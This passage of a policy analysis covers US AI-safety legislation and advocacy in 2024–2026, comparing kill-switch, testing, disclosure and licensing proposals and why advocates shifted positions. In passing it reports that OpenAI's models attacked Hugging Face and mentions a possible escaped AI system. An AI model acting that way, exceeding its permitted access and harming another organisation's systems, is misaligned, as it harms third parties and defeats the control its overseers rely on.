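Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require leading developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have, and also to slow or suspend them. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

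"Could cause" is a lower standard than "imminent," so Homeland Security might be able to act against Holt sooner than the commerce secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. The two bills might also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act makes its own orders the exclusive remedy for imminent catastrophic risks.

Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require a developer to register its model and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists these duties but mentions no power to refuse a release. Holt would lose half of its six-week lead, but could then apparently release its model whatever the NSA found.

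Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by computing power. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This definition addresses Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would miss small but dangerous models. But a small developer might not know it was covered until someone had tested or modified its model.

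### The companies' proposals

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June. The law would incorporate the state laws, override the state versions, and require developers to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for evaluation before release. Altman had told senators in 2023 that models should have to pass such tests, but under his company's blueprint, CAISI could not block a model that did badly, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

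Khan reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that much of it depends on things that do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI. The blueprint never defines "severe risk," although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but building the federal tests would take years, and developers might face few working rules in the meantime. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the tests with the companies that would be tested.

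Khan also raised the concentration objection against this fairly mild plan. OpenAI wrote that regulation should not lock in today's industry structure, but the audits and evaluations it proposed would impose a cost on any start-up that reached the frontier. How much that matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint doesn't specify either.

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. A year earlier, the company had asked only for disclosure. Its new plan is closer to licensing than anything in the September letter, in which a coalition of the company's critics did not ask for a government veto. Anthropic made the proposal two days before the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its own models, so it was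 not reacting to that order.

### The stalled talks in Congress

The letter was badly timed. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on the day of the letter, said that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

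Republican leaders were divided. While Thune was working on a bill that could block releases, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies "can self-police." Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Senate talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Her position was softer than the letter's third demand, which would let states go further than the federal standard however strong it was.

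Disclosure remained easier to propose. Eight days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Two of the senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, had also sponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill.

By 29 September the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trahan kept working on the FRONTIER Act. According to Targeted News Service, she published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised to release the full text later.

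None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump, who called concern about AI risk a "hoax" in September, can still veto whatever they pass. Moran is also helping to launch a House caucus on AI safety with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, predicted in a post quoted by Newsweek that none of this would restrain the industry, arguing that technology executives write the rules for themselves and fund the politicians who vote on them.

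## Comparing the explanations for the shift

Several groups that campaigned for transparency laws in 2025 are not known to have ever called for licensing, so they may have had no licensing demand to drop. The table shows what the main participants asked for in each of four years, with the two companies last. A dash means no known request that year, and "none known" means no known call for licensing in any year.

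| Who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Position on licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Licensing | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal testing; binding standards | Changed |
| Future of Life Institute | A pause, then licensing | — | Ban on superintelligence | Binding standards | Changed |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Licensing | Licensing (Blumenthal) | Federal testing, with a plan for licensing | Federal testing | Softened |
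| Helen Toner | Workshops on licensing | — | Transparency and audits | — | Turned against it |
| Anderljung and co-authors | Standards, perhaps licences later | Reports to government; broad principles | — | — | Conditional from the start |
| Center for AI Policy | — | Four permits | One permit | Inactive | Kept asking |
| ControlAI | — | Ban on superintelligence; licences | — | — | Asked in 2024 |
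| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | — | — | International halt | Binding standards (one leader) | Thinks it too weak |
| Scott Wiener | Outline of SB 1047 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal regulator and standards | None known |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | — | SB 1047 | — | Binding standards | None known |
| Economic Security California Action | — | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Binding standards (national affiliate) | None known |
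| Americans for Responsible Innovation | — | — | Federal standards and audits | Binding standards | None known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | — | SB 1047; disclosure | Ban on superintelligence | Binding standards | None known |
| Secure AI Project | — | — | SB 53 | Binding standards | None known; appeared after the veto |
| OpenAI | Licensing | Opposed SB 1047 | Voluntary partnership | Federal tests that cannot block a release | Changed |
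| Anthropic | — | Mixed views on SB 1047 | Disclosure | Government power to block releases | Moved towards it |

### How large the shift was

Four organisations sponsored SB 1047, SB 53 or both, and Encode is the only one of them known to have called for licensing.

Policy specialists discussed licensing much more in 2023, but often as a future measure. Anderljung and colleagues listed it as one option and did not think models at the time warranted it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung works, was just as cautious in its response to a White House request for advice. GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* listed duties that developers should have, such as risk assessments and outside scrutiny, and added that deploying a frontier model "may require a license" in the future.

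Others supported licensing with fewer conditions. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Luke Muehlhauser (2023) proposed licensing both large computing clusters and the development of frontier models. Though he called his proposals tentative, the idea had support inside a major funder of AI safety, Open Philanthropy, where he worked.

In California, Wiener was pursuing an approach other than licensing from the start. At the end of the 2023 session, about six months before SB 1047, he published an outline that he described in the podcast *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) as largely consistent with the later bill. Blumenthal and Hawley were proposing their federal licensing regime at about the same time as the outline.

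The shift from licensing to transparency was therefore mostly a change in what specialists recommended and what some national campaigners requested. Between 2024 and 2025, the California sponsors instead gave up a duty to take reasonable care, which audits and large penalties would have enforced. That was probably the greater loss in practice, because SB 1047, which contained that duty, needed only the governor's signature to become law, while the Center for AI Policy's permit bill had no sponsor in Congress.

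### The case for a tactical retreat

Wiener's account is the best evidence that the California campaign retreated for tactical reasons. He told the professors that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly," so SB 53 became mainly a transparency law. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener kept the two parts he considered least controversial and waited to hear from Newsom's experts.

Before the experts had reported, Wiener told KQED that he might include "some or all" of their recommendations, which makes sense if he mainly wanted a bill the governor would sign. The experts hardly discussed legal liability, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out, and Wiener left it out of his bill. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their views, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). Most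 of the industry then stayed neutral in public.

Supporters of SB 1047 attributed its veto to politics rather than to flaws in the bill. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* blamed pressure on Newsom from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the opponents had won because they had spent decades building political influence, longer than the safety movement had existed.

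If advocates had retreated for tactical reasons, we would also expect them to ask for more when they could, as the Future of Life Institute did in October 2025. On 3 October its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, called the signing of SB 53 a landmark and said that more work remained (*Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, 2025). Less than three weeks later, on 22 October, the institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence.

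That November, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that SB 53 would not require a company to act if it discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market. ARI wanted a federal agency that could set minimum safety measures, change which developers the law covered and respond to emergencies.

In early 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. He evidently thought Newsom was the obstacle and saw nothing wrong with audits. By May he was running for Congress. His campaign platform, *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), states that "transparency is not enough" and proposes a federal regulator, minimum safety standards and independent checks.

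Even then he did not ask for licensing. Under his platform, a court could halt a company's development work, but only after repeated and wilful violations. Holt, the hypothetical developer with ambiguous biological results, could be fined for a reckless release, but a single misjudgment would be unlikely to stop its launch.

Some of the evidence fits this reading less well. When Calvin announced that Encode was co-sponsoring the expanded SB 53, he said he was "thrilled" with a bill that turned companies' voluntary promises into law, and Scott Wiener's office described it in much the same way. These statements are weak evidence because campaigners seldom advertise a bill as second best while legislators are still considering it. Wiener's remark in October 2025 that he had no specific plans for AI legislation in 2026 is slightly stronger evidence, though SB 53 had only just been signed.

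Economic Security California Action may not have retreated, since SB 53 kept the public computing cluster the group had wanted. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), published by its national affiliate, Economic Security Project, gives the cluster as much prominence as the transparency rules.

### The case for a change of belief

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave two explanations for his company's position in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The first sounds tactical, since he wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, which "felt like all that was possible." He also wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach at the time.

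A company can believe both that a strict law would be premature and that it would never pass. Anthropic's response to SB 1047 in 2024 helps to separate the two beliefs, because the bill might have passed and Anthropic still hesitated. Amodei said he had mixed feelings about the bill because he feared that rules written too early would miss the main dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where he thought minor requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. Amodei later asked for the government to have the power to block releases, which makes it less likely that he gave this reason only because Anthropic disliked regulation.

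Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, made a fuller case for disclosure on its merits. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. They start from four assumptions:

1. AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which rules would work.
3. A technology with large military uses will need some government oversight eventually.
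4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. They want compulsory disclosure and reporting, followed by independent audits. They would also protect whistleblowers, expand government testing and pay enough to hire experts. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and innovation would hardly be affected. Because the stakes are so high, they think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be worth the money.

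Winter and Bullock reject licensing modelled on drug approval because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also criticise SB 1047's $100 million threshold. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model.

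The DeepSeek example is a better argument against fixed definitions than against licensing. Winter and Bullock themselves want an agency to define frontier models and keep that definition current, and a licensing agency could do that too.

They also argue that their measures are "more politically realistic," and urge readers who want stricter rules to support those measures while continuing to campaign for more. People who had retreated from stricter rules and people who had changed their minds about them could therefore both follow this advice.

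An earlier LawAI publication was much friendlier to licensing. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* called a system for licensing AI hardware and the creation and distribution of frontier models "one promising strategy." But this does not prove that anyone at LawAI changed their mind, because a research institute can publish people who disagree.

Uncertainty about the right rules explains the positions of researchers and Anthropic better than it explains the California campaign. Researchers had published their doubts before the veto, but the sponsors of SB 53 backed a bill that included independent audits until Wiener removed the audits to reduce opposition.

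### What the September 2026 letter can show

The 20 organisations that asked the Senate for binding standards in September 2026 may have been returning to old demands or responding to new evidence. Advocates who had retreated would ask for more once frightening events had made Congress receptive, as would those who had sincerely wanted to wait for evidence, once it arrived. Both groups would cite the summer's incidents, as the signatories of the letter ARI published did.

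LawAI's staff seem to have responded to the evidence. On 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, Bullock (2026) was still advising governments to avoid overregulation. In late August his colleague Mackenzie Arnold said that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient," according to LawAI (2026). Arnold called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and a government ready to respond to the next one. Winter and Bullock had already favoured incident reporting in April, so Arnold's demands were not entirely new, but they were more urgent.

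The dates help distinguish between the explanations for some signatories. ARI had asked for government standards and independent verification ten months before the letter, so the summer's incidents cannot have given it the idea. But the dates don't settle the question, because evidence of AI's risks had been accumulating since before the summer. ARI's November 2025 memo already cited companies' warnings that their models might help people make biological weapons, and Wiener published his platform about a month after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model.

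Most of the letter looks like a return to earlier demands. Its requests for standards and audits closely resemble what ARI wanted in 2025, and the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted audits in 2024. Advocates responding to the Hugging Face attack would ask for measures that might have prevented or exposed it, and the letter contains one such request, for more examination of models before companies use them internally. ARI had not asked for this in its memo.

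The next Congress, which Democrats will control, will provide another test. If 2027 passes without serious incidents, advocates who follow the evidence should have no reason to ask for more than they did in September. Those who had been held back by politics are likely to ask for more anyway, although the threat of a veto by President Trump may keep them cautious. Private strategy documents from 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence, because they would show what the sponsors wanted before they knew what they could get.

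### New organisations and familiar people

In California, much the same people asked for less in SB 53 than they had in SB 1047, although the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Thomas Woodside had worked on SB 1047 as a policy analyst at the Action Fund, according to Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He later co-founded the Secure AI Project and was a lead advocate for SB 53, according to the notes to The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*. Calvin likewise moved from the Action Fund to Encode.

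A change of personnel explains more of the shift in Washington. The Center for AI Policy was still calling for deployment permits when it ran out of money in 2025. If funders had kept it going, someone would probably still have been lobbying Congress for permits in 2026. The group's closure does not explain why Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which had both supported licensing and survived, put their effort into other things.

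Newcomers did join the coalition. Only four of the 20 organisations behind the 2026 letter had sponsored either California bill or were affiliated with a sponsor. The others included consumer groups and campaigners for better government. The organisations still asked for considerably more than SB 53 requires, which suggests that the newcomers' arrival had not weakened the coalition's demands.

### Whether anyone dropped a demand because of the concentration objection

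No organisation in the table is known to have given up licensing because it feared concentrated power. The Center for AI Policy cut its four permits to one to win over Republicans. When Wiener removed the new regulator from SB 1047, Calvin explained that some people worried about its overhead. Toner came to fear concentrated power too, but she recalled that specialists had first doubted whether licensing would work.

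The nearest thing to an example comes from LawAI and concerns emergency powers. Winter and Bullock wrote that such powers had for years been a central focus of AI governance research, because an escaped AI system or an engineered virus would require a very fast response. They left emergency powers out of their own recommendations because they were "basically convinced" that the danger of governments abusing control over AI should limit the authority governments get. They pointed to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they thought officials were using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. But they acknowledged that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

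ARI had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. It argued that any federal law would have to give officials legal authority to respond to an imminent catastrophe.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the clearest example of someone persuaded by the objection. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, described him as an early proponent of government regulation around training large models. In June 2024 Clark wrote, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *gpt2 five years on*, that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to require a licence for developing AI. He argued that governments rarely give power back, so whatever authority they receive today is the least they will have in future. He also had a tactical worry that safety advocates underestimated how unpopular their ideas were and how strong a backlash they might provoke.

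Clark wrote this almost four months before the veto, so he was not making excuses for a defeat. But he was speaking for himself, and he may never have supported licences in particular. He still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems could do.

Two years later Amodei's company asked for a government power to block or reverse the release of a model. Amodei tried to meet the objection by limiting that power. Officials could use it only against four specified risks, after an assessment by a qualified third party, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. Wiener also worried about abuse by the executive branch, and accused the Trump administration of trying to bully AI companies. He still wanted a regulator, but with civilian parts of the government overseeing it and the courts holding the power to halt development.
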